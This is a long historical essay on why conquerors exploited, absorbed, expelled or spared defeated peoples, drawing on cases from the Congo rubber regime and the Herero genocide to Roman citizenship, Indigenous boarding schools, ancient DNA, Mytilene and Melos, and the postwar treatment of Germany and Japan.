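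The rubber came from wild vines, and collectors often killed the vines to get it quickly. As the vines near a village disappeared, men had to walk further into the forest to meet the same quota, which left them less time to hunt and farm. A company with a long-term interest in the district might have reduced the quota to let the vines and villagers recover. But the companies paid their agents partly by the amount of rubber they sent back, and most agents stayed only a few years. An agent who demanded less rubber from a village would have lost his bonus, and the benefit would have gone to his successor. The companies were also in a hurry because rubber plantations in Asia would soon produce a cheaper supply.

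The historians Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina, whose figures Lowes and Montero cite, estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. This estimate is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand, and some demographers think the loss was much smaller. Many of the victims died of sleeping sickness, smallpox or hunger, but forced labour made people more vulnerable to all three. The evidence for lasting harm is better. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero compare people on either side of the old concession boundaries, which officials had drawn without regard to local conditions. Those on the side where the companies operated are still poorer, less educated and less healthy.

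### The Herero and Nama

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, some officials argued openly that a people should be spared because the colony needed its labour. In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-herding people who had been losing their land and animals to settlers and traders, rose against German rule and killed more than 100 settlers and soldiers. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat them and then negotiate. He told Berlin that it would be enough to make them "politically dead", and that destroying them would be a serious economic mistake because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and especially as labourers.

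Berlin gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who had no interest in negotiating. In August his army defeated the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau in the north of their country. Tens of thousands of people fled into the Omaheke, a dry region to the east, and German troops kept them away from the waterholes. On 2 October Trotha announced that his soldiers would shoot every Herero man found inside the German borders, armed or not. He would no longer accept women and children, but would drive them back to their people or have them shot at. In a separate instruction he told his soldiers to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, though they could only run back into the desert.

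Leutwein protested and lost his authority over the war. Missionaries also objected. In Berlin, the chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, sympathized with Trotha's aim but doubted that the army could achieve it. The chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, advised the Kaiser to withdraw the order because it was unchristian, would damage the colony's economy and would harm Germany's reputation. The Kaiser agreed in December, but many of the Herero had already died of thirst by the time his decision reached the colony. Since Bülow made these arguments together, we can't tell how much the need for workers influenced the decision.

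The army then put the survivors in concentration camps, along with many of the Nama, a people from the south who had begun their own revolt in October 1904. Prisoners, including women and children, built railways and unloaded ships, and the army hired some of them out to settlers and private companies. The army's own records show that 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907. One of the worst camps was on Shark Island, a cold, windy place off the southern port of Lüderitz. So many Nama died or fell ill there that engineers building a quay ran short of workers.

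The colony badly needed labour, but the employers had not bought these prisoners and lost little when one died. The camp officers also regarded them as defeated enemies who deserved punishment. The settlers who would need workers in later years could not make the army feed the prisoners properly in 1906.

Estimates of the Herero population before the war are usually between 60,000 and 80,000, though some are lower. A 1911 census counted about 15,000. The Nama fell from about 20,000 to fewer than 10,000. Under regulations issued in 1907, Africans needed the governor's permission to own land or cattle and had to carry passes, which left most Herero and Nama with little choice but to work for Europeans. Leutwein's policy was eventually adopted, but it saved only a minority of the Herero. The colony was now so short of workers that recruiters brought men from the far north.

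### Survival without freedom

Russian landowners had a stronger reason than any of these employers to keep their workers alive. They couldn't buy imported replacements, and a serf's children would work for the landowner's heirs. Domar points out that Russian serfs grew in number even though many had half their time or less to work for themselves. Their labour helped to keep them alive because they were costly to replace, but it didn't make them free. A master lost more when a more valuable serf ran away. Landowners could flog serfs, and by the eighteenth century they could sell them away from their families.

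Domar thought that workers in a poor farming society were more likely to gain their freedom when there were too many of them. As the population grows and land runs short, wages fall until hiring a hungry free man costs an employer little more than keeping a serf, so the employer has no reason to go to the trouble of owning people. Domar noted that serfdom was declining in western Europe by about 1300, when the region was crowded, many peasants had no land and their labour had become cheap.

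## When were defeated peoples absorbed?

A Russian serf could spend his whole life working for a landowner without gaining any standing in the landowner's society. Other rulers took defeated peoples in as members, but their terms differed widely. Rome offered them legal rights and left most of their customs alone. The governments of the United States, Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families so that Indigenous customs would die out.

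### How Rome extended citizenship

Roman armies razed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors as slaves. But over several centuries Rome also gave citizenship to many of the peoples it conquered, which was unusual for an ancient city state.

*The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE* (Lavan, 2016) describes how Rome extended citizenship in stages. Early Rome gave citizenship to immigrants, some conquered communities and slaves freed by citizens. Most other Italians were allies who had to supply soldiers but couldn't vote. Many of them revolted in 91 BC, and Rome responded by giving citizenship to all free people in peninsular Italy. Julius Caesar extended it to northern Italy in 49 BC. By AD 14, between 4 and 7 per cent of the free population of the provinces were citizens, many of them Italian settlers.

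Under the Roman emperors, a non-citizen could earn citizenship by serving 25 years in the army's auxiliary units. Until AD 140, his children received it too. In towns with a privilege called the Latin right, men became citizens by holding local office, and their close relatives became citizens with them. Emperors also granted citizenship to individuals and whole towns. A citizen had some protection from violence by Roman officials and could appeal against a death sentence.

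Rome got soldiers in return. By about 130 the auxiliary units had places for some 218,000 men. The promise of citizenship cost the treasury little, and Lavan assumes that only 35 to 55 per cent of recruits lived long enough to claim it. Rewarding town officials with citizenship also gave leading families a reason to support the empire, but citizens still led many of the provincial revolts of the first century.

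In 212 or early 213 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the empire's free inhabitants. At least two thirds of free provincials probably gained citizenship from this edict, although historians used to think it changed little because most people who mattered were already citizens. The estimate comes from a simulation by Lavan. He listed about 40 unknown quantities, such as the size of the army and the number of slaves that citizens freed, and gave each a range wide enough to cover every plausible value. A computer then picked random values from these ranges 50,000 times and calculated how many provincials would have been citizens by 212. In 95 per cent of the runs, between 15 and 33 per cent of free provincials were already citizens. The result depends on the ranges Lavan chose, but he set them to make a high figure more likely.

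The historian Cassius Dio, who lived through Caracalla's reign, thought the emperor granted citizenship to raise money, since citizens paid taxes on inheritances and on freeing slaves that other people did not. Dio was a senator who loathed Caracalla, so he may not have been fair. But the motive is believable, because Caracalla had raised soldiers' pay and strained the treasury, according to Ancient Rome Live's *Edict of Caracalla*. In what seems to be a surviving copy of the edict, Caracalla presents the grant as a way of thanking the gods.

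The edict left out slaves, who Lavan estimates made up between 6 and 20 per cent of the provincial population. It also seems to have excluded the *dediticii*, a group that included some peoples who had surrendered in war and some freed slaves with criminal records. The only copy is damaged in this passage, and historians disagree about who the *dediticii* were and what they were denied. Legal equality among citizens didn't last, because Roman courts increasingly gave lighter punishments to people of high rank.

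Absorption often came long after the violence. Caesar's conquest of Gaul in the 50s BC killed or enslaved hundreds of thousands of people, and about a century later the emperor Claudius admitted Gaulish nobles to the Senate. Most of the people who benefited were born after the conquest.

### Ottoman religious communities

The Ottoman Empire ruled Christians and Jews for centuries without trying to turn most of them into Muslims or Turks. *The Ottoman Millet System*, co-written by Karen Barkey, describes this as non-territorial autonomy, in which rights belonged to a community's members wherever they lived and not to a region. The leaders of each religious community, or *millet*, ran schools, charities and places of worship, administered family law, and helped collect some taxes, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Day 2*. Non-Muslims paid a poll tax and owed the state loyalty. In return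 they could practise their religion and did not have to serve in the army.

They had a lower status than Muslims. For example, a Christian's testimony against a Muslim usually counted for less in an Islamic court. The empire also absorbed some Christians by force. From about the late fourteenth century to the seventeenth, officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. The parents had no choice, though some of the boys rose to be grand vizier, the highest office under the sultan.

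Historians have come to doubt that there was ever a single "millet system". *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno 2025) traces the idea to Alford Carleton, who proposed it in 1937, and argues that the Ottoman government followed its own changing interests. Until the late seventeenth century it mainly wanted revenue from the Christian churches. It then strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul to stop Catholic missionaries from converting their followers. From the mid-nineteenth century it tried to control the clergy, fearing that foreign powers would use them as an excuse to intervene.

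This history suggests that Ottoman tolerance was more a policy that suited the rulers than a principle. Even so, it let communities keep their religion, languages and own leaders for more than four hundred years, which a policy of assimilation would not have done.

### Boarding schools and child removal

The US army officer Richard Henry Pratt founded a boarding school for Native American children at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879. He summed up his aim in 1892 as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." Pratt rejected the view that Native Americans could not live as equals, and he believed he was rescuing his pupils. Staff at schools like his cut children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Pupils often spent half the day working. The schools mostly prepared boys for farm work or a trade and girls for housework, so even a child who did everything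 the teachers asked could expect a low place in white society.

The Interior Department, which had overseen the system, investigated it between 2021 and 2024. The second volume of its *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories and another 1,025 institutions with similar aims. By 1926, more than 80 per cent of school-age Indigenous children, over 60,000 in all, were in boarding schools run by the government or by churches, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died*.

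Newland confirmed that at least 973 children had died at the federal schools. *Indian boarding school investigation puts billion-dollar figure on genocidal policy* (2024) reports that nearly 80 of these deaths were in 1926 and that 135 of the children were Navajo. The true number is certainly higher, since many schools kept poor records or sent sick children home to die. A few months later, the *Washington Post* searched more widely and counted 3,104 deaths. ScheerPost's *Government Releases Stunning New Tally of the Historical Harms* (2024) reports that the government had spent more than $23 billion on the system and that the department called for a formal national apology. President Biden apologized in October 2024.

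Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools. Churches ran most of the schools with government money, and the last one closed in the 1990s. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official in charge of Indian affairs, told a parliamentary committee in 1920, "I want to get rid of the Indian problem." He meant to continue until Canadian society had absorbed every Indian in the country. His department already knew that the schools were dangerous. In 1907 its chief medical officer, Peter Bryce, had found that nearly a quarter of the pupils covered by reports from 15 prairie schools were dead, mostly from tuberculosis.

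Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission confirmed more than 3,200 student deaths. It concluded in 2015 that the schools were part of a policy of "cultural genocide", by which it meant destroying the things that allow a group to continue as a group. The 1948 treaty does not use this term, but it covers taking a group's children by force. In 2022 Canada's House of Commons went further and unanimously described what happened at the schools as genocide.

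Australian officials removed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children to institutions, missions and white foster families. They concentrated on children who also had European ancestors. In 1937 a conference of the country's Aboriginal affairs administrators resolved that the destiny of Aboriginal people "not of the full blood" was their "ultimate absorption" by the wider population. Many of the administrators expected those of solely Aboriginal descent to die out. A national inquiry in 1997 estimated that governments had taken between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children between 1910 and 1970. The range is wide because records are missing. There is also no reliable national count of the children who died.

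The inquiry concluded that the removals were genocide, because their main aim was to end Indigenous identity. In the same year, Australia's High Court ruled that the law behind removals in the Northern Territory had not authorized genocide, since it required officials to act in the interests of the people affected. The findings differ partly because the judges interpreted the text of one law, whereas the inquiry also considered what officials had said they wanted. The Australian government apologized for the removals in 2008 but didn't call them genocide.

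Wolfe counted all this as a form of elimination, since a child who stopped being Indigenous would have no claim to land. Canadian law fits his argument. From 1857 an Indian man could gain the same rights as other Canadians only by giving up his legal status as an Indian, and only about 250 people had accepted by 1920. A Gaul or Syrian who became a Roman citizen faced no such choice, and some men served 25 years in the army to gain citizenship. People seem to have welcomed absorption when it added to what they already had.

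### Mylonas on foreign backing

In *The Politics of Nation-Building*, the political scientist Harris Mylonas proposes an explanation for why states accommodate, assimilate or exclude minorities. Accommodating a minority means letting it keep a separate identity and some institutions of its own, and excluding it means deporting, segregating or killing its members. Mylonas starts with the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire. Ottoman officials regarded them as the most loyal of the Christian communities and accommodated them until 1875. By the 1890s the government was persecuting them, and in 1915 the Young Turks began to destroy them. The Armenians' religion and language had not changed. But after Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1878, the European powers made the sultan promise reforms in the Armenian provinces, and Ottoman leaders increasingly saw the Armenians as a tool of foreign enemies.

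In Mylonas's theory, the choice depends on which foreign power, if any, backs the minority, and on whether the state is content with the international order, including its own borders.

| The minority's foreign backer | If the state is content with its borders | If the state wants to change them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Assimilation | Assimilation |
| An ally of the state | Accommodation | Accommodation |
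| An enemy of the state | Assimilation, with settlers from the majority moving into the minority's region | Exclusion |

A state that mistreats a minority backed by an ally may lose that ally. If an enemy backs the minority, the minority's loyalty becomes a security concern. A government that wants to keep the land it has can try to assimilate the minority, which takes a generation or more, but one that expects to fight for new territory may be unwilling to wait.

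Mylonas tested the theory on the Balkan states after the First World War, which were poor and mostly rural and had nearly all been under Ottoman rule. These similarities make it easier to rule out wealth or political history as the explanation. *Cross-National Variation* (Mylonas 2013) reports strong support for his predictions. Neither a minority's size nor having a national homeland elsewhere made a significant difference to its treatment. Minorities that had once dominated the majority, such as Muslims in Christian states, were no more likely to be excluded once he took foreign backing into account. A difference in language and religion made accommodation more likely than assimilation, but didn't help predict which minorities would be excluded.

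Serbia's treatment of its Albanians is a useful case because the policy changed while the two peoples stayed the same. Serbia excluded them between 1878 and 1915, when it was expanding, and tried to assimilate them after 1918. In about 1924, Ahmed Zogu took power in Albania and crushed an Albanian rebel movement that had troubled Serbia. The Serbian king then began to see Albania as an ally and treated the minority better, according to the Wilson Center. When Mussolini's Italy drew Albania to its side, Serbia went back to assimilation.

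*The Politics of Nation-Building*, Kendrick Kuo's review in E-International Relations, notes that the theory got 19 per cent of the Balkan cases wrong. Mylonas examines these failures in *Odd Cases* (2013). Romania accommodated its Hungarians although an enemy backed them. Greece accommodated Muslims in the north after the war but made them move to Turkey after 1923, so the case's classification depends on the year a researcher chooses. Kuo adds that Mylonas doesn't explain what happens when an ally and an enemy back the same group. Mistreatment could also lead to foreign backing, rather than result from it, since a minority that its government already mistreats has more reason to look for help abroad.

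Mylonas limits the theory to states that have a clear idea of who belongs to the nation and can govern the whole population directly. He expects multiethnic empires to accommodate different groups by default, with or without an ally's support, which fits the Ottomans until nationalism spread among their rulers. The theory has had no worldwide test. Mylonas (2013) points out in *Application of the Theory Beyond the Balkans* that foreign support is often secret and that governments lock away or destroy the records. A newer dataset, described in ETHNICGOODS's *Nation-Building Policies Dataset Codebook* (2026), covers policies towards different groups from 1945 to 2020, but researchers would still need evidence of who was secretly backing those groups.

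If Mylonas is right, a powerful foreign ally protects a minority only while that ally is on good terms with the minority's rulers. A minority with no foreign allies is unlikely to be expelled, but its rulers have little reason to let it keep its identity. Native Americans were in a similar position in the late nineteenth century, having lost their last important foreign ally when Britain made peace with the United States in 1815.

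### What ancient DNA can and can't show

Most absorption in human history happened before anyone could write about it. But geneticists can recover DNA from old bones and estimate how much of a later population's ancestry came from the area's earlier inhabitants.

The oldest well-studied case is the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, mainly through interbreeding between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. The share was probably higher at first, because natural selection has since removed some of it. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so larger populations of modern humans may have absorbed many of the last ones. Modern humans may also have outcompeted them for food or killed them. The DNA doesn't show how the two groups treated each other.

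Britain's population changed much more completely. After about 2500 BC, people with a style of pottery called Bell Beaker arrived from the continent. Much of their ancestry came from herders on the grasslands north of the Black Sea. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) traces the newcomers mainly to the area around the lower Rhine and Meuse rivers. It estimates that they replaced 90 to 100 per cent of the ancestry of Britain's earlier farmers, who had begun building Stonehenge.

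The timing is less certain. Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, studied 30 people from 12 burial sites in south-west England. All those who died before about 3100 BC had the earlier farmers' ancestry, and all those who died after about 2550 BC had mainly the newcomers'. They had no skeletons from between those dates, and burials were rare for much of that time. The later people had about 20 per cent farmer ancestry, but so did people on the continent, so the newcomers could have brought it with them. Some may also have had local ancestors, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

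A team led by Morten Allentoft found two such changes in the genomes of 100 ancient people from Denmark, published in 2024. Farmers whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey arrived about 5,900 years ago and replaced nearly all the ancestry of the local hunter-gatherers within a few generations. About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern grasslands replaced the farmers.

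A population's share of ancestry can shrink without a massacre, so these results do not by themselves show genocide. Suppose that newcomers are 10 per cent of an island's people, that they and the natives rarely have children together, and that the newcomers' numbers grow one percentage point a year faster than the natives'. The newcomers would be 90 per cent of the population after about 440 years. This is only an illustration, but the gap in the burials from south-west England is long enough to fit either a change this slow or a rapid and violent one.

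Disease could produce the same result. Another study published in 2024 found plague in 17 per cent of 108 people buried in Scandinavia, nearly all in Sweden, at about the time the farming population there declined. The burials may also be misleading, because people who cremated their dead left little DNA. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, Ian Armit and David Reich compare two possibilities, that people who used Beaker pottery colonized Britain or that migrants arrived more gradually over several centuries, which archaeologists could easily miss. They also note that people in Iberia used the same pottery but kept mostly local ancestry, so the pottery alone can't show who moved.

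Direct evidence of killing would be skeletons with wounds, dating from around the time the newcomers arrived. At Charterhouse Warren in Somerset, attackers killed and butchered at least 37 people, including children, but this happened between about 2200 and 2000 BC, centuries after the newcomers' arrival.

DNA can sometimes show absorption more clearly. Olalde and Altena's team found that people in the wetlands of the Netherlands and nearby areas kept about half their ancestry from hunter-gatherers for some 3,000 years longer than people in most of Europe. All 43 men examined from the early and middle farming period had male lines typical of hunter-gatherers, while 50 of 71 people had female lines typical of farmers. Women from farming communities had evidently joined the hunter-gatherers and had children with them. The genes would look the same whether these women married by agreement or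 were captured.

### What survived absorption

Ancestry and identity can survive separately. In Roman Gaul, most people were descended from those Caesar had conquered, but they eventually gave up Gaulish and thought of themselves as Romans. Greek speakers in the eastern provinces also came to call themselves Romans, but kept speaking Greek. Ottoman Armenians kept their church, language and a clear identity, but this also made them easy for a hostile government to find.

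The boarding schools failed to eliminate the peoples they were meant to absorb. The United States now recognizes more than 570 Native nations, and an Interior Department official called the policy's failure "undeniable" in California Indian Education's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Indian Boarding School Initiative*. But many Native languages have few or no fluent speakers left, partly because children beaten for using them did not teach them to their own children.

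The Taíno lost more. By the late sixteenth century, Spanish officials believed almost none were left in the Caribbean. Geneticists have since found that about 61 per cent of people in Puerto Rico descend from a Native American woman through their mothers, although far fewer descend from a Native American man through their fathers. Many of those women had children with Spanish men who held power over them. Some of their descendants now call themselves Taíno and are trying to reconstruct the language from the words Spanish speakers borrowed and the few others colonists wrote down.

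## Why did some victors spare enemies they could have destroyed?

Rome admitted Gaulish nobles to its Senate about a century after Caesar's conquest, when everyone who had fought in the war was dead. Restraint is harder to explain just after a victory, when the victor is still angry and the loser can't resist. Some victors have been magnanimous even then, treating a defeated enemy better than they had to, though most of them also expected to gain from it.

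### Athens and Mytilene

Mytilene, the largest city on the Greek island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, and surrendered a year later. According to Thucydides in *The Mitylenian Debate*, the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every grown man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a warship with the order. By the next day, many citizens thought it cruel to destroy a whole city for what some of its people had done, and the authorities allowed a second debate.

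Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, wanted the assembly to stand by it. He told the Athenians that their empire was a despotism, which its subjects obeyed only because Athens was strong. He said that Mytilene couldn't claim Athens had oppressed it, because it had kept its own government and fleet, and that its common people had joined the revolt along with the nobles. If Athens punished such a city lightly, every ally would rebel on the slightest pretext, because it could win freedom at little risk. Cleon also argued that people who had attacked Athens without cause would be dangerous if they lived, and that pity was wasted on anyone who would never return it.

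His opponent, Diodotus, also made no appeal to pity. He said the assembly had to decide how to make the Mytileneans useful, whatever their guilt. He thought the threat of death deterred few rebels, since nobody starts a revolt without expecting to win, but that it would affect what they did once the revolt began to fail. As things stood, a losing city would surrender while it could still repay the cost of the war and go on paying tribute. If surrender meant death, it would hold out to the end, and Athens would pay for a long siege and capture a ruin. (The Mongols later spared cities that submitted early for much the same reason.) Diodotus added that the common people of most cities preferred Athens to their own nobles. In Mytilene they had surrendered the city as soon as they got weapons, and killing them would teach common people elsewhere to side with the nobles.

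Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second warship set out about a day and a night after the first. Its rowers ate at their oars and slept in turns, and it arrived just after the Athenian general had read the first order.

The peace was still harsh. Athens executed more than 1,000 men as leaders of the revolt, though some historians suspect that a copyist got the number wrong. It also took Mytilene's ships and pulled down its walls. Athens divided most of the island's land into 3,000 plots, set aside 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenian citizens. The Lesbians farmed the land and paid these citizens two minae a year for each plot. The rent on 2,700 plots comes to 90 talents a year. Thucydides puts the yearly tribute from the whole empire at about 600 talents, so the surviving farmers were valuable.

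Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Athens had the same interests on both days. Diodotus had also opposed the massacre at the first meeting, and lost. He got a second hearing because many Athenians had begun to regret the vote, and he may then have argued from interest because Cleon had made pity sound weak. But Thucydides admitted that he wrote speeches partly according to what he thought each situation called for, so we can't be sure how closely either speech matches what the assembly heard.

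### Melos

The Athenians did not always follow Diodotus's advice. In 421 BC they recaptured Scione, another city that had revolted, and killed its men. Five years later they attacked Melos, a small island that Spartan colonists had settled. Melos had refused to join the Athenian empire but, according to Thucydides in *The Melian Dialogue*, had at first stayed neutral in the war. Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers, and its envoys offered to let the Melians keep their land if they became allies and paid tribute.

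In Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice with the Melians, saying that it matters only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians therefore appeal to Athens's interests. They call the right to invoke fairness in times of danger a "common protection", which Athens would need itself if it ever fell, and warn that attacking a neutral island would drive other neutrals to Sparta's side. The Athenians answer that they fear independent islanders and resentful subjects more than mainland states, and that their subjects would think them weak if they left Melos alone.

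The Melians were Spartan colonists, and they expected Sparta to help them because it would lose the trust of its other friends if it abandoned them. No help came, and they surrendered unconditionally after a siege of several months. The Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers to take the land.

Several differences could explain why Athens spared Mytilene but not Melos. Mytilene's common people had helped Athens by forcing the surrender, whereas the Melian leaders had kept the Athenian envoys from speaking to their people. Mytilene was also much larger, so Athens had more revenue to lose by destroying it. The Melians had refused an offer of terms, and killing people who surrender late can encourage others to surrender early. Diodotus's reasoning could be used to support such killing, though he did not mention this. Finally, Thucydides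 reports no second debate about Melos, and the assembly might have changed its mind if it had waited a day, as it did about Mytilene.

The Melians were right that Athens might one day need mercy. When Sparta won the war in 404 BC, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, according to the Athenian writer Xenophon. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, saying that it would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece in the wars against Persia. Instead, it took nearly all of Athens's fleet, demolished its main walls and controlled its foreign policy. Sparta was also becoming suspicious of Thebes, so it had a reason to keep Athens as a counterweight.

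### The Morgenthau Plan

By September 1944 American leaders expected to defeat Germany but disagreed about what to do with it afterwards. The Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, wanted to make the country too weak to start another war. Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944) includes his department's proposal to split Germany into two states, put the Ruhr, its main industrial region, under international control, give German factories to the countries Germany had devastated, and send Germans abroad as forced labour. The occupiers would have taken no responsibility for rationing, housing or jobs.

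The plan also called for executing the Nazi leaders without trial, according to Crimes of War. It did not call for killing ordinary Germans, but many would probably have died because Germany had too many people to live by farming. Mann would presumably class the plan as a callous policy, since it left the Germans to solve that problem by themselves.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany had been the largest supplier to ten other European countries and that its industry supported about 30 million more people than its farmland could. He thought keeping Germans on the edge of poverty would condemn them to servitude, distract them from the Nazis' guilt and cause lasting resentment. Such methods, he wrote, "do not prevent war; they tend to breed war". Stimson wanted to try the Nazi leaders and control German industry without destroying it. Time's *The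 Policy of Hate* reports that the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, agreed with him about the danger of revenge. But neither department wanted a gentle peace. A State Department paper in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1944) recommended "a rock-bottom standard of living for the Germans".

Morgenthau took his plan to Quebec, where Roosevelt was meeting the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their talks of 14 September records that Churchill accepted the plan, after violently opposing it the evening before. The next day he dictated a memorandum, reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*, that looked forward to making Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". According to Morgenthau's diary, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*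 on that day's meeting, Churchill's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, objected to the memorandum. Churchill answered that Britain would take over Germany's export trade, and that if he had to choose between his own people and the German people, he would choose his own. He and Roosevelt also initialed papers that day on continued American aid to Britain. Churchill had tears in his eyes at one point in that discussion, and his need for the aid may have made him more willing to accept Morgenthau's plan.

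Churchill and Stimson both appealed to their countries' interests but reached opposite conclusions. Churchill was thinking about the markets Britain could win from a ruined competitor, and Stimson about the trade all of Europe would lose.

The plan soon reached the newspapers, and the public reacted with hostility. Crimes of War quotes a cabinet member, apparently Stimson, who recalled that Roosevelt first claimed someone had tricked him with the memorandum, then admitted he had made a great mistake. In December, Roosevelt wrote in *Memorandum by President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State* (1944) that Germany should "come back industrially to meet her own needs" but not export anything for some time.

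### From punishment to recovery

The first orders for the occupation kept some of Morgenthau's severity. The *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945, German History in Documents and Images) required the American commander to treat Germany "as a defeated enemy nation", take no steps towards its economic rehabilitation, and keep its living standards no higher than those of neighbouring Allied countries. But he also had to estimate the supplies needed to prevent starvation, widespread disease or unrest that might endanger his troops. The directive stayed in force until mid-1947.

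By then the policy was expensive. Herbert Hoover, a former president who had organized food relief during and after the First World War, reported on Germany to President Truman in March 1947. His report, in the Hoover Presidential Library's *Addresses Upon the American Road*, explains why the occupiers could not both restrict German industry and stop paying for German food:

- Germany had grown about 85 per cent of its own food before the war. The loss of its eastern farmland had cut this to about 64 per cent.
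- The Allies' limits on industry would also cut fertilizer production, and harvests would fall further.
- Germany would need to import more than $1.25 billion of food and animal feed a year, but the same limits would stop most exports of steel, machinery and other heavy goods, which had earned 60 to 70 per cent of its export income.

American and British taxpayers were already paying about $600 million a year for relief in Germany. Hoover calculated that a pastoral Germany was possible only if the Allies exterminated 25 million people or moved them out. He wanted to free every industry except arms and rely on inspectors to prevent rearmament.

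American policy had begun to change before Hoover's report. In his *Stuttgart Speech* (1946), Secretary of State James Byrnes promised the Germans a government of their own and warned that Europe would recover slowly if Germany became "a poorhouse". General Lucius Clay, a senior commander of the occupation, later claimed to have given Byrnes the idea. In Ideas on Europe's *75 years ago, a road map of hope for Germany*, Clay recalls fearing that western Europe could never recover with an economic vacuum in Germany.

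In June 1947 Byrnes's successor, George Marshall, proposed a programme of aid to rebuild Europe. The United States spent about $13 billion on it between 1948 and 1952. Britain received about $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion and West Germany $1.4 billion. West Germany received less than half as much per person as Britain, though it had also received more than $1.5 billion in earlier relief. Much of West Germany's aid was formally a debt, but in 1953 the United States agreed to forgive well over half of it.

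### The Germans who lost their homes

The same peace was much harsher for Germans further east. About 12 million fled or had to leave their homes in eastern Europe and in the German provinces that Poland and the Soviet Union took. Estimates of the death toll range from about 500,000 to two million. At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders approved the removal of Germans from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and asked for it to be "orderly and humane". The expulsions had already begun, and they were often disorderly and inhumane.

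American officials worried about who would feed these Germans. Stimson (1945) wrote in July, in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, that the Germans living in areas promised to Poland "cannot be shunted to American responsibility". A paper in *Potsdam Conference (TERMINAL)* discussed the economic effects if "ten or twelve million Germans are dumped into the rump Germany".

Poland and Czechoslovakia had motives for expelling Germans that the United States lacked. Nazi Germany had used Czechoslovakia's German minority as a pretext for taking its border regions, and had gone on to occupy both countries. Their governments wanted revenge, and they didn't want to keep a minority that a future German state might use against them. This resembles Mylonas's finding that states tend to exclude minorities backed by an enemy when borders are changing. Poland also needed homes and farms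 for Poles who had left the eastern territory it lost to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted no German land for settlers, so it gave up much less by letting Germans stay.

### Japan

American policy in Japan changed in a similar way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Basic Directive for Post-Surrender Military Government in Japan Proper* (1945) aimed at disarmament and democracy, but did not make the occupiers responsible for rebuilding the economy. The United States kept the emperor on his throne, partly because his orders made the occupation easier to run.

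In May 1947 Hoover urged the War Department to drop its limits on Japanese industry. He wrote that he sympathized emotionally with harsh punishment when he thought of the American and Chinese dead, but that the United States had to live with 80 million Japanese people. Feeding them would cost about $400 million in the next year. One of his six reasons for letting Japan produce more was that it could serve as "a bulwark against the Communist invasion of Asia". American aid to Japan during the occupation totaled about $2 billion.

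### Why a victor might limit its own power

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that victors may restrain themselves to make the benefits of winning last longer. A state that has just won a major war is unusually powerful but expects its lead to shrink. It can use force to get what it wants while the lead lasts, or it can create rules and institutions that weaker states accept. Those states will agree only if they believe the victor won't dominate or abandon them, so the victor accepts limits on its own power, for instance by promising to consult its allies. In return, it spends less on enforcement and may keep much of its influence after its lead has gone. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more credibly because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

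His reasoning depends on how long the victor expects to stay ahead. Suppose the victor can take 10 units of wealth a year by force for as long as its lead lasts, or 6 a year for 30 years under rules that others accept. If the lead will last 10 years, force brings in 100 units and restraint brings in 180. If it will last all 30 years, force brings in 300, so the victor no longer has this reason to hold back. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of using force. Including it would make restraint more attractive in both cases.

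After 1945 the United States tied itself to weaker states through the International Monetary Fund, NATO and other institutions, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. The rival explanation is that Americans needed allies against the Soviet Union. Randall Schweller, reviewing Ikenberry's book, doubted that institutions can bind a state as powerful as the United States and gave more weight to the Cold War. Byrnes himself described the purpose of his Stuttgart speech in these terms, calling the programme "a battle between us and Russia over minds" (quoted in Nuremberg Media's *Reaffirmation of US Policy Regarding Germany*, 2021).

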